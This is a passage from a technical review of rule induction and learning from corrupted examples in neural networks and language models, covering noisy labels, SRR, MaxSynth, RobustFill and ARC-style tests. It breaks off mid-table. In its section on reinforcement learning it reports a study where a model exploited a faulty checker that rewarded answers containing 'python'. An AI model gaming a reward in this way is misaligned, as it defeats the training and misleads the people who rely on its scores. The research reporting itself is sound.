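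Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained a network on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the examples corrupted. At 80%, the training set held about 1,300 correct sums and 5,100 wrong ones, but because the errors were spread over 112 wrong answers, the right answer was still about 28 times as likely as any particular wrong one. The network did poorly on new sums, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, accuracy became nearly perfect. The network had learned the rule, and the memorised errors were masking it. This filter works only if the experimenter already knows the form of the rule. A more general method, which kept the most influential neurons, recovered much less.

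Transformers can also compute the right answer to a corrupted example after memorising the wrong one. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 40,000 four-digit sums, 5% of them wrong, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. After 4,000 training steps, the models gave the right first digit for almost all the corrupted sums, although they had only seen wrong answers to them. They began to memorise the wrong digits after about 5,000 steps. Even at the end of training, the researchers could use the logit lens to read the right first digit from the second-to-last layer for about half of the corrupted sums. The final layer then replaced it with the memorised digit.

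A memorised error of this kind does no more harm than an exception clause that names the exact list [4, 9, 2, 6].

Stopping training before the memorising starts can help only if the network learns the rule first, which doesn't always happen. Liu and Lu found that their networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones. They calculated each update from the whole training set, and they think a wrong example then has a larger individual gradient than a correct one. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described networks that learn a rule long after they have fitted all their training examples, so stopping early would prevent them from learning it.

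### Altered steps in worked solutions

Language models often train on solutions with every step written out. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) tested what happens when some of these steps are corrupted. They trained Qwen3-4B to apply chains of operations to strings of Greek letters, such as reversing the string or moving its first letter to the end. Each step contained the operation, the string before it, the string after it, and the operations still to come. In 5%, 10% or 20% of the steps, the researchers blanked out two of these four parts or replaced them with random symbols.

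The table gives accuracy (%) on new chains of three, five and seven operations. In the third training set, the operation that swaps letters in pairs appeared only in single-step examples.

| Training chains | Test length | No errors | 5% of steps | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 3 | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 99.4 |
| | 5 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 96.6 |
| | 7 | 88.9 | 90.5 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
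| Three and five steps | 3 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 |
| | 5 | 97.9 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| | 7 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Swapping only in single steps | 3 | 96.8 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 96.9 |
| | 5 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.5 |
| | 7 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 87.1 |

The errors did no visible harm. The small gains probably mean little, because the clean and noisy runs had different limits on answer length. The corruption was also mild, since blanks and random symbols don't train the model on a competing operation.

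Liang and colleagues then trained two models on 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, after deleting one step or changing the number in it in up to half of the solutions. With half of them corrupted, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on school word problems fell from 39.1% to 37.7%, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 79.2% to 75.7%. Qwen2.5-3B had scored 64.4% before this training, so the errors removed nearly a quarter of what clean training added, although Liang and colleagues describe both models as strongly resistant to noise.

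### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

In the reinforcement learning that developers use for mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times without seeing a worked solution. Software compares each final answer with a stored label, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. A wrong label can therefore mislead the model only if one of its attempts reaches the same wrong answer.

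Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, separate wrong labels by whether the model ever produces them as answers. An inactive label is one the model never produces, so every attempt fails and the model learns nothing from that problem. An active label is a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, and training then rewards the reasoning that led to it.

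Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 800 mathematics problems. Inactive errors were strings that the model was unlikely to write, and active errors were wrong answers that it had just produced. The table shows the model's average score (%) on six mathematics tests after training, compared with 24.8% before.

| Wrong labels | Inactive | Inactive, with relabelling | Active | Active, with relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
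| 10% | 44.5 | 44.9 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 44.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 44.9 | 35.5 | 41.9 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 38.9 | 35.0 | 37.2 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 25.1 |

Inactive errors act much like missing data. When 90% of the labels had inactive errors, only 80 problems still had usable labels, yet the model improved by 11 points. Active errors do more damage. With 10% active errors, the model scored six points lower than with 10% inactive errors, and with 90% it scored lower than before training.

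Early in training, the model improved on mislabelled problems almost as fast as on correctly labelled ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to shared weights, because learning to solve one problem helps with others. In their analysis, the right answers gain ground as long as

γ(1 − ρ)G_c > ρG_n

where ρ is the noise rate, G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the updates from correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much of the benefit carries over from one problem to another. If the two kinds of update are equally strong and half of the benefit carries over, the limit is one wrong label in three. The analysis also assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong label, so it doesn't cover a problem where the label matches the model's favourite mistake.

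The relabelling method uses this early improvement. If the model's most common answer to a problem stays the same and becomes more frequent, the method replaces the stored label with that answer. *DE-Venus* (2026) also reports gains from relabelling at every noise rate, but its largest gains are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so it may not be an independent test.

Some earlier studies had reported that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong labels. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that at least 16% of the "wrong" labels in one of the datasets behind this claim were right. After they removed these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining labels scored 9% lower on a standard mathematics test than when trained on clean labels. It did no better than a copy rewarded only for putting an answer in the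 required format. Some of the improvement from training on noisy labels may therefore not come from the labels. With 10% of labels wrong, the score dropped by only about 1.5%.

### Why a prompt is less forgiving

The most obvious difference between a training set and a prompt is the number of examples. One error in a ten-example prompt leaves nine correct examples, whereas Du and colleagues' transformers still had 38,000 correct sums to learn from. A training set can easily contain the thousands of examples that Angluin and Laird's guarantee may require.

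The task also differs, because a network in training doesn't have to write one rule that accounts for all its data and can store a corrupted example separately from the rule.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. The training experiments mostly involve one skill and measure the share of individual answers that are right, which is more lenient than task accuracy. A network that solves 95% of new sums would get all ten right on a ten-sum test only about 60% of the time.

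None of these training studies tests the same model with the corrupted examples in a prompt. An experimenter could do this with addition in base 7 by prompting a model with ten sums, one of them wrong, and comparing the results with training on the same ten sums and training on 10,000 sums with the same error rate. If training on ten sums failed as often as prompting with them, the number of examples would matter more than where they appear.

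### When more data doesn't help

A large training set offers much less protection when the errors all follow the same rival rule. In the idealised calculation above, 2,000 such errors would have a combined strength of 2,000 instead of 45. Once they make up most of the examples that distinguish the two rules, more data only strengthens the wrong rule.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) varied how consistently a faulty checker made the same error during reinforcement learning. The checker accepted answers containing the word "python" even when they were wrong. Training collapsed when it did this every time. When it did this 80% of the time, learning was much slower but didn't fail completely, and at 50% learning was close to normal. The model could exploit the fault only when the reward was reliable enough.

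A model's own mistakes are similarly consistent. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the wrong labels were answers the same model had given earlier, and it received on average 149% more reward from them than from correct labels. Training therefore rewarded the model for repeating what it already tended to do and gave it little incentive to find the right answer.

Human errors can also follow a pattern. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples of questions translated into database queries and found mistakes in 372. Five models were between 5.7% and 12.1% more accurate when trained on the corrected set than on the original. An algorithm designed to compensate for noisy rewards didn't reliably recover the lost accuracy.

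A large training set does little to help a model learn a rare rule when some examples are corrupted. Suppose a million sums include only ten in base 7, no more than a prompt could hold, and 5% of all the answers are wrong. There is a 40% chance that at least one of the ten base-7 answers is wrong, and the other 999,990 sums are all evidence for a different rule.

A model's familiarity with the subject also affects how well it tolerates wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that results worsened once half or more of the labels were wrong for Llama models learning mathematics and for Qwen models learning graph puzzles, which are scarce in ordinary training text. The Llama models earned about the same reward during training however many labels were wrong, which suggests they were memorising the wrong labels.

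## Methods that make rule induction tolerate bad examples

A large training set often has enough correct examples to outweigh its errors, but a prompt with ten examples does not. It can help to have the model infer rules from only some of the examples, which may contain no errors, or to accept an exception only if it explains enough examples to justify its length. Other methods train the model beforehand on imperfect or uncertain data. Researchers have tested several of these methods on corrupted examples, but mostly with older language models or other kinds of learners.

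### Looking for rules in half of the evidence

Li and colleagues designed a method called Sample-steered Rule Refinement (SRR) for their noisy lists, ciphers and sums. With ten seen examples, it works like this:

1. Split the examples into two halves. Ask the model for a rule, written as a Python function, from each half and another from all ten.
2. Run the three rules on all ten examples and keep the one that reproduces the most outputs.
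3. Stop if the share of outputs it reproduces has reached a set threshold.
4. Otherwise, show the model the current rule with some of its successes and failures, and ask for a new rule.
5. Replace the current rule only if the new one reproduces more of the ten outputs. Go back to step 3, for at most three revisions.

Li and colleagues compared SRR with written reasoning, self-consistency (several attempts and a majority vote) and self-refinement, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own rule without running it. The table gives task accuracy (%) with one bad example in ten. "SRR, step 2" is the accuracy of the rule SRR selects before any revision.

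| Task | Model | Written reasoning | Self-refinement | Self-consistency | SRR, step 2 | SRR, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List Functions | GPT-4o | 40.4 | 39.6 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 57.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.0 | 47.2 | 56.0 | 62.8 | 64.8 |
| Caesar | GPT-4o | 85.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 72.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Atbash | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 23.0 | 29.0 | 51.0 | 52.0 |
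| | DeepSeek-V3 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 |
| Addition in base 8 | GPT-4o | 8.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 51.0 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 83.0 | 74.0 | 93.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |

Across the seven kinds of task, SRR came first or tied for first in 13 of 14 comparisons. The exception was the Keyboard cipher, where DeepSeek-V3 scored 15.7% by writing a function straight away and 11.0% with SRR. GPT-4o scored only 5% in base 7 with SRR, presumably because the model seldom proposed the right rule, and SRR can only select from the candidates it is given.

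Li and colleagues report an average drop in accuracy under noise of 2.1% for SRR, compared with 3.6% to 8.5% for the other methods. These averages count every change as a drop, even where accuracy rose. Letting gains offset losses gives average drops of 0.7 points for SRR, 3.6 for self-consistency, 4.4 for self-refinement and 5.5 for written reasoning.

Most of the improvement came before revision. For GPT-4o on List Functions, the rule selected in step 2 scored 11.6 points higher than self-consistency, and revision added another 3.2. Revision mattered more in base 8, where it raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 40% to 51%.

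It's less clear whether SRR's gain comes from using halves of the examples. SRR also tests its candidate rules on the examples, whereas self-consistency only takes a vote. When Qiu and colleagues had GPT-4 propose five rules from a full set of clean examples and used an interpreter to choose among them, accuracy rose by 10 points, which is close to SRR's gain. Li and colleagues don't compare SRR with a version that draws all three rules from the full set, so we can't separate the effect of using halves from the effect of testing the rules.

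Much of SRR's lead over self-consistency is present even when the examples are clean. On List Functions, GPT-4o scored 13.2 points higher with SRR when all the examples were correct and 14.8 points higher when one was wrong. For DeepSeek-V3, the lead rose only from 8.4 to 8.8 points. The clearest sign of extra noise tolerance is GPT-4o's result on Atbash, where the lead grew from 15 to 23 points.

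### How often a half is clean

If only one of the ten examples is bad, one half is always clean. If two are bad, one half is clean only when both bad examples are in the other half. After the first bad example is placed, four of the nine remaining places are in the same half, so the chance is 4/9, or 44%. With three bad examples, the chance is 4/9 × 3/8, or 17%.

Drawing more subsets would improve these odds. The table shows how many random subsets a model would need for a 95% chance that at least one is clean:

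| Bad examples in ten | Chance that one of two halves is clean | Subsets of five needed | Subsets of three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 44% | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 17% | 35 | 9 |

Smaller subsets are more often clean, but they contain less evidence. In the earlier comparison with a single rival rule, the choice between the two rules remained unsettled four times as often with three correct examples as with five. A clean subset also helps only if the model can infer the rule from it. A model that reads every cipher as a Caesar shift will probably still do so when given five clean words.

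Guaranteeing that half the examples are clean doesn't make results stable either. When Li and colleagues replaced one example in ten with a bad one, DeepSeek-V3 with SRR changed from success to failure or the reverse on 31 of 100 Atbash tasks, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 without SRR. Some of these changes would probably have happened without the bad examples, because SRR adds randomness to the model's responses to get varied proposals.

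### The rule that fits best can still be wrong

SRR selects the rule that reproduces the most seen examples, including the bad ones, so it keeps the main flaw of ordinary refinement. In the list task, suppose the model sees examples 1 to 4 in the first half and 5 to 8 in the second. The first half is clean and leads it to infer "remove the last number". The second might lead it to infer the same rule with the clause about lists beginning with 4. This patched rule fits all eight examples, so SRR selects it.

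Testing each rule only on examples the model didn't use to find it makes matters worse in the list task. *Learning MDL Logic Programs From Noisy Data* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2023) describes an older system, Metagol_nt, that tests rules this way. The true rule came from examples 1 to 4, so its test includes the corrupted example 5, and it gets three out of four. The patched rule is tested on the first four examples and gets them all right, because none of those lists begins with 4. The test favours the patched rule because it leaves out the bad example that rule was made to fit, whereas a rule found from clean examples is always tested on the bad ones.

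The stopping threshold offers some protection. If it is 90%, a true rule that fails only on the one bad example in a set of ten is accepted without revision. If it is 100%, the model is repeatedly prompted to revise that rule with the words "But this rule is not correct". Choosing a good threshold therefore requires some idea of the noise rate. The threshold also doesn't help if a patched rule has already been selected in step 2.

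SRR's small losses on List Functions suggest that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 didn't often patch their rules successfully, though Li and colleagues don't report how many of the final rules reproduced a bad example.

### Charging for exceptions

A penalty for length can stop a learner from choosing a rule that has been patched to fit bad examples. Researchers have developed this idea furthest in inductive logic programming, where a learner infers logical rules from background facts and examples labelled yes or no. For example, a rule might place a list in a category if its first number is 1. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) shows how a single wrong label can force a learner that must fit every example to add an extra clause.

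MaxSynth, the system that Hocquette and colleagues built, looks for the set of rules with the lowest total of

number of literals + number of wrong labels

A literal is a single statement within a rule. The rule about lists beginning with 1 has two, the conclusion and one condition. A clause that accounts for one odd example therefore raises the total, because it adds at least two and removes only one. A clause with four literals has to correct at least five errors to lower the total.

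MaxSynth first collects small rules that cover at least one positive example, even if they also cover some negative ones. A solver then finds the combination that minimises the total size of the rules plus the number of examples they misclassify. Hocquette and colleagues prove that the result is optimal by this measure, and report that the system copes with noise rates of up to 30%.

The user doesn't have to supply a noise rate, but the formula implies one. With yes-or-no labels, encoding a wrong label takes log₂((1 − η)/η) more bits than encoding a right one, where η is the noise rate. If a literal takes 3 bits to write, penalising a literal and an error equally is equivalent to assuming that 11% of labels are wrong. At 5 bits per literal, the assumed rate is 3%.

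The penalty also excludes some correct rules when there is little data. With no rule, MaxSynth gets every positive example wrong, so it selects a rule with six literals only if there are at least seven positive examples. A prompt may contain fewer. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) describes a similar limit for a learner that is penalised for each example it ignores. With few examples, the learner was more likely to fit the noise or ignore correct examples.

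Sharma and colleagues replaced this simple count with the message lengths described earlier, which depend on an explicit prior for the error rate. They scored 10,000 random programs per task with both measures and compared the best program under each. On 30 datasets with 10% to 50% noise, there was no significant difference in accuracy. At 50% noise, they gave half of the examples a random label, so roughly a quarter of all labels were wrong if about half of the random ones were right by chance.

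Sharma and colleagues' prior may explain the lack of improvement. For the noisy tasks, they assumed about one error in 5,000 examples and gave this assumption as much weight as 5,000 observations. In the earlier comparison between a rule and the same rule with a 20-bit exception, a learner with that noise rate would prefer the version with the exception by about 5 to 1. They call the prior too optimistic and expect a better one to help. Their measure did improve accuracy when there were few examples or when nearly all the examples had the same label.

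Hocquette and Cropper (2026), in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming*, compared seven ways of scoring rules on more than 1,000 tasks. None was consistently best, but description length and counting errors did best overall. Description length performed poorly when there were few positive examples, and preferring shorter rules sometimes made predictions worse.

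SRR could use a length penalty in steps 2 and 5 without extra model responses. The difficulty would be deciding how much to penalise each extra piece of Python. If the penalty is too small, the method still selects patched rules, and if it is too large, the method rejects real exceptions.

### Typing errors in spreadsheets

A learner can also avoid harmful exceptions by writing its rules in a language that can't express them. In *RobustFill*, Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to write short text-editing programs from examples. In one task, the user wants surnames first but has mistyped two examples as "Smith, Jhn" and "LEe, Frank". The right program produces "Smith, John" and "Lee, Frank", so a system that requires programs to match every example exactly rejects it.

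To handle typing errors in the given examples, Devlin and colleagues added random typos to the training examples and selected the program whose outputs needed the fewest character edits to match the given ones. If a given output has one mistyped character, the right program's output is only one edit away from it. Corrupted outputs still count as evidence because most of their characters are correct.

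"RobustFill: Neural Program Learning under Noisy I/O" tested a neural network on 205 real spreadsheet tasks, each with four examples to learn from and six to test the resulting program. The network's accuracy fell by about two percentage points for each wrong character added to the examples. With noise, it solved 80% of the tasks. FlashFill, the Microsoft Excel feature that fills a column from a few examples, solved 92% without noise and 6% with it.

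Selecting the closest fit is much safer here than in SRR. The programs join pieces of text, such as the last word or a comma, and their language has no if-statement, so they can't treat John differently from everyone else, whereas a Python function can.

Limiting the language in which rules are written may also exclude the right rule. *Inductive Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data* (Handa and Rinard, 2020) describes a method that finds the programs whose outputs are closest to the given ones, then chooses the shortest of those programs. On some tasks with telephone numbers, no program within the size limit was correct, so the method returned programs that kept the digits but made only some of the required changes to the punctuation.

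Counting character edits works for typing errors but not for errors produced by a different rule. For example, a sum worked out in base 10 and placed in a set of base-7 additions isn't a mistyped version of the right answer, and may share few digits with it.

### Weighing several rules

Many real questions have no single rule that settles every case. For example, whether a headline attracts readers depends on several things that the text only partly reveals. *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose rules in plain words, then uses statistics to weight each rule.

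The model sees 20 labelled texts and proposes up to five rules. It then applies every rule to every training text and records a vote z of +1 for yes, −1 for no or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. The system discards rules that apply to less than a fifth of the texts. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, gives each remaining rule a weight w and combines the votes:

probability of yes = σ(b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …)

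Here b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. In a task about which of two tweets gets more retweets, a rule favouring a personal voice had a weight of 0.223 and one favouring clarity had 0.178. If these two rules disagree and nothing else matters, the tweet with the more personal voice has only a 51% predicted chance of getting more retweets. Finally, the system shows the model the 20 texts with the largest prediction errors, asks for new or revised rules, and repeats the process until accuracy on a separate validation set stops improving.

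With DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, RLIE averaged 73.5% accuracy on six tasks, compared with 66.9% for the refinement loop of Qiu and colleagues, which improves a single rule. RLIE's statistical step combined the rules better than the language model did. When Yang and colleagues gave the model the finished rules and asked it to make the predictions itself, it averaged 70.8%, and adding the rules' weights to the prompt lowered this to 68.6%.

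Discarding rules that seldom apply should remove most exception clauses, since a clause that covers one example in eight falls below the limit of one in five. The revision step is riskier because, if the current rules predict well, the texts with the largest errors will include many with wrong labels, which the model then tries to explain. Useless new rules should fail on the validation set if its labels are mostly right. Yang and colleagues' main experiments don't include deliberately corrupted labels, so it is unclear how well this protection works.

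### Training a model to expect uncertainty

RobustFill learned to handle typing errors because its training examples contained them. Phua (2026) applied a similar idea to logical rules in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*. Phua trained a small network on random rules, some with wrong labels, then gave it new tasks without further training. The network relies on summaries, such as how often a condition holds among the positive examples and among the negative ones. A single wrong label changes these figures only slightly.

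| Accuracy (%) | No wrong labels | 30% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Phua's network | 92.3 | 87.4 |
| RIPPER, a classical rule learner | 98.4 | 70.3 |
| Decision tree | 100.0 | 69.9 |

The two older methods were more accurate than the network when fewer than about 15% of the labels were wrong, so tolerating errors made the network less accurate on clean data. The network also averaged only 69.7% on 14 real datasets, compared with 82.7% for the best method trained separately on each dataset.

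*Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives language models practice with uncertain evidence in general. A strong model invents a situation, such as a series of sports matches, and writes a probabilistic program that specifies how chance and hidden quantities, such as each player's strength, produce the results. Software calculates the probability of each answer given the observed results. A smaller model then trains on these probabilities instead of on a single right answer.

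In one pattern in this material, a player wins consistently but loses one match. A sensible estimate of the player's strength falls only a little, because the loss can be put down partly to bad luck. A learner should respond in much the same way to one example that breaks a good rule. The program includes a noise model, so the training targets already reflect how much one odd result should count.

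Training Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, on about 10,000 such situations raised the squared correlation (R²) between its estimates and people's from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for the programs themselves. The model also became better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, its calibration error fell from 0.281 to 0.112, although its accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.2%. Training on the average answer instead of the full set of probabilities reduced the calibration error only to 0.216.

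In these tests, models give estimates and multiple-choice answers rather than rules. A model could learn to doubt a surprising match result and still add an exception to a rule to fit a mistyped list. The same approach could produce training material for rule induction by generating examples from random rules, adding errors at a known rate and using software to calculate how likely each candidate rule is.

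### What each method needs

| Method | Form of the rule | Information about noise | Main cost | Tested on corrupted examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRR | Python function | A stopping threshold | Up to six responses per task | Yes, with 10% of examples wrong |
| MaxSynth | Logical rules | None from the user, but a fixed price per error | Enough positive examples to justify a rule | Yes, up to 30% |
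| Minimum message length | Logical rules | A prior for the error rate | A costly search | Yes, with 10–50% of examples relabelled at random |
| RobustFill | Text-editing program | Typing errors in the training data | 256 million random training programs | Yes, with typing errors |
| Phua's network | Logical rules | Wrong labels in the training data | Training on random rules | Yes, up to 30% |
| RLIE | Weighted rules in words | None | Separate training and validation data, and about 12 million tokens per task | Not in the main experiments |
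| Probabilistic-program training | None stated | Built into each program | About 10,000 invented situations | Not on input-output examples |

SRR is the only method here that works without changes for someone who has just ten examples and a language model. It requires a rule that software can run, so it suits lists and ciphers better than questions about headlines. RLIE can handle rules in ordinary language, but ten examples are too few to estimate its weights and check them on separate data.

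Stronger reasoning may reduce the need for SRR. With one bad example in ten, DeepSeek-R1 without SRR solved 68.4% of the List Functions tasks, compared with 64.8% for DeepSeek-V3 with SRR. But the bad example lowered R1's score by 7.6 points and V3's score with SRR by only 2.8, so R1 might still have done better if given the examples in halves.

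## Whether correct answers come from an inferred rule

A model can give correct answers without having inferred the rule. Researchers who test models on corrupted examples usually assume that a model that succeeds on clean examples has inferred the rule, and that the error in the corrupted examples then causes it to answer incorrectly.

### Several routes to one answer

Take the list task without its error and ask a model for the output for [9, 3, 1]. The model might answer [9, 3] because it has worked out that the last number goes. It might also recognise a stock programming exercise and recall the solution, or imitate the most similar example, [6, 2, 9] → [6, 2], and ignore the rest. Or it might have settled on "keep the first two numbers", which fits only the four examples with three numbers. The answer is the same each time, but the model should respond differently when someone changes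 the examples:

| Source of the answer | One example corrupted | One good example removed | All examples replaced with others that follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred rule | No change if the learner allows for errors, otherwise a different or patched rule | No change while the rest single out the rule | No change while the new ones single out the rule |
| Recalled rule | No change while the rule is recognisable | No change | No change |
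| Imitation of a similar example | Wrong answers for inputs close to the bad example | Wrong answers for inputs that were close to it | Answers depend on which examples are close |
| Rule that fits some of the evidence | No change if the rule never fitted that example | Usually no change | A different partial rule may look best |

Recall is the hardest to separate from inference, since choosing among known rules is itself a form of induction, but counterfactual tasks help.

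### Stating a rule and applying it

A model may also infer the right rule and still answer wrongly. Qiu and colleagues found this with GPT-4 on MiniSCAN, the task with made-up words. The grammars from GPT-4's refinement loop solved 85% of the tasks when a parser (software that applies a grammar mechanically) used them. When GPT-4 applied the same grammars itself, it solved almost none. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a vote over several answers closed the gap.

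Qiu and colleagues find this puzzling because people can normally use a rule they have just worked out. However, these grammars are recursive, and a single mistake fails the whole task, so a person working by hand might also do badly. The result still shows that wrong answers are poor evidence that a model lacks the rule.

The opposite problem appears when GPT-4 gives outputs without stating a rule. On MiniSCAN it got 61.7% of individual answers right this way but didn't solve a single task completely. On List Functions, the published averages also show how often it was right on the tasks it failed:

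| How GPT-4 answered (List Functions) | Individual answers right | Tasks solved | Answers right on unsolved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave each output directly | 65.1% | 39.6% | 42% |
| Stated one rule, which an interpreter ran | 51.6% | 42.4% | 16% |

Direct answers were right more often overall than answers from stated rules, but many of those right answers came on tasks that the model didn't fully solve. The model could produce this pattern by imitating similar examples, or by having the right rule and sometimes misapplying it. Qiu and colleagues then tested lists longer than any in the prompt. Accuracy fell more for direct answers than for stated rules, which fits imitation, although longer lists also give the model more chances to make mistakes.

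Newer models can still score lower when they have to act on an inferred rule than when they only state the answer. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) compared the two in the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY*. The player reads accounts of earlier adventures and has to work out, for example, that a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it and its role determines the colour. The game score gives full credit for success at the first attempt and partial credit for later success, so a model that acted on its own answers should score at least as well in play as when it only states them. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.10 lower in play on rules about items and 0.27 lower on rules about which steps to take and in what order. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.20 lower on items but 0.11 higher on steps, where the chance to try again seems to have helped.

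### Copying from the examples

*MIRAGE* (2024) found that models could answer new cases correctly with fewer examples than they needed to state the rule. They tended to rely on the examples closest to the new input, which the paper calls neighbour-based reasoning. This works well when the new input is similar to the examples, so correct answers on such inputs don't show whether a model inferred the rule.

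Zheng and colleagues tested whether correct answers come from an inferred rule by varying how much evidence the models saw. For each game, they found the smallest set of accounts that determines the rule, then gave GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B none of that set, a third, two thirds, all of it or twice as much. In most games, performance rose as the evidence approached the point where it determined the rule. In four of the eight games, it then levelled off even as the models got more examples. Both the rise and the levelling off would be expected if the models were inferring the rule.

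In another game, the guardian's role determines the weapon's size for some classes and its colour for others. The models' scores peaked on incomplete evidence and then fell as more was added, as they would for a player who copies weapons from the accounts. If one weapon in the accounts is correct, a player who picks among them at random is right half the time when there are two, but only one time in eight when there are eight. The same model can apparently infer a rule in one game and copy in the next.

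People beat the strongest model by 13% on average in play and by 30% in stating the rule, though only seven people took part. The models may have known some rules they couldn't put into words. But some models stated almost no rules correctly and still played better than people who had missed the rule, which suggests copying. For rules about steps, the models' correlation between stating the rule and playing well was also only 0.36, which could be due to chance.

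### Correct grids with unintended rules

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which models had to give both the rule and the answer. The test used ConceptARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles about simple ideas such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. Each puzzle shows a few correct examples. The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into rules the designers intended, unintended rules that still fit every example, and rules that don't fit them all.

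OpenAI's o3, with a code tool, got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, and only about 7% of people's did (9% if we leave out human rules that nobody could classify). The published percentages also show how well each kind of rule served o3 across the 480 test cases:

| Rule that o3 stated | Cases | Correct grid |
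|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 96% |
| Unintended, but fits every example | 137 | 55% |
| Doesn't fit the examples | 65 | 35% |

Only about 23 of o3's 363 correct grids came with a rule that failed to fit the examples, so o3 had usually found a rule that fitted them, though often not the one the designers intended. More than half of its wrong grids also came with rules that fitted every example. These errors seem to come from a poor choice among hypotheses, or too few examples, rather than a failure to form a hypothesis.

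Many of the unintended rules used the digits that stand for colours in the text version of the puzzles. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to choose the colour in the middle, but Claude Sonnet 4 listed the numbers that appeared least often, sorted them and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right grid. People saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have found this rule, and nobody has tested whether they would if they saw digits. Other rules listed a separate case for each example, much like a rule built entirely from exception clauses.

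When the team replaced the digits with symbols such as ! and ?, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a related benchmark, fell from 77–81% to 63–67%. The intended rules don't depend on the digits, so some of the original correct answers probably relied on something other than those rules. Unfamiliar symbols may also be harder for a model to process.

A model could make up its stated rule to suit its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the rule described the model's answer grid in more than 90% of cases, even when the grid was wrong. This makes the rules informative, but it doesn't prove that the model used them to produce the grids.

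### More tests of the same rule

Many wrong rules can produce the correct answer to a single test case. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote 1,600 new puzzles, each with three seen examples and ten test examples. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models they tested in their standard form, got 63.5% of individual grids right. It solved at least one test example in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%.

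The model's correct answers cluster by puzzle, as they would if it had a sound rule for some puzzles and a partial one for many others. If they had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten grids in about 1% of puzzles. Slips probably also explain some of the puzzles where it solved fewer than ten, since one miswritten grid is enough to spoil a full score.

The number of seen examples also matters. A small network trained only on these puzzles solved all ten test examples in 2% of the puzzles when each puzzle had three seen examples, and in 58.3% when each had 24.

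Mondorf and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal values just after the third seen example, before any test input. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, had more similar values than puzzles that didn't in 73.4% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike. The values therefore contained some information about the operation before the model had a test input to match with a similar example. But a puzzle's rule specifies much more than an operation such as recolouring, and the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the information about the operation to answer.

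### Other uses of a rule

Someone who understands a rule can do more with it than produce outputs. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested five other uses on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1: writing the rule as a program, judging whether new pairs follow it, inventing a pair, repairing a corrupted pair, and working back from an output to an input. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 got 84–89% of the ordinary grids right. Each of five models passed all five tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles.

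Part of that drop comes from combining the tests, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five 59% of the time. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of a set of 50 new puzzles.

The judging test comes close to asking whether recent models can recognise a corrupted example. The table shows the share of pairs that each model misjudged (%):

| Pair to judge | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
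|---|---|---|---|
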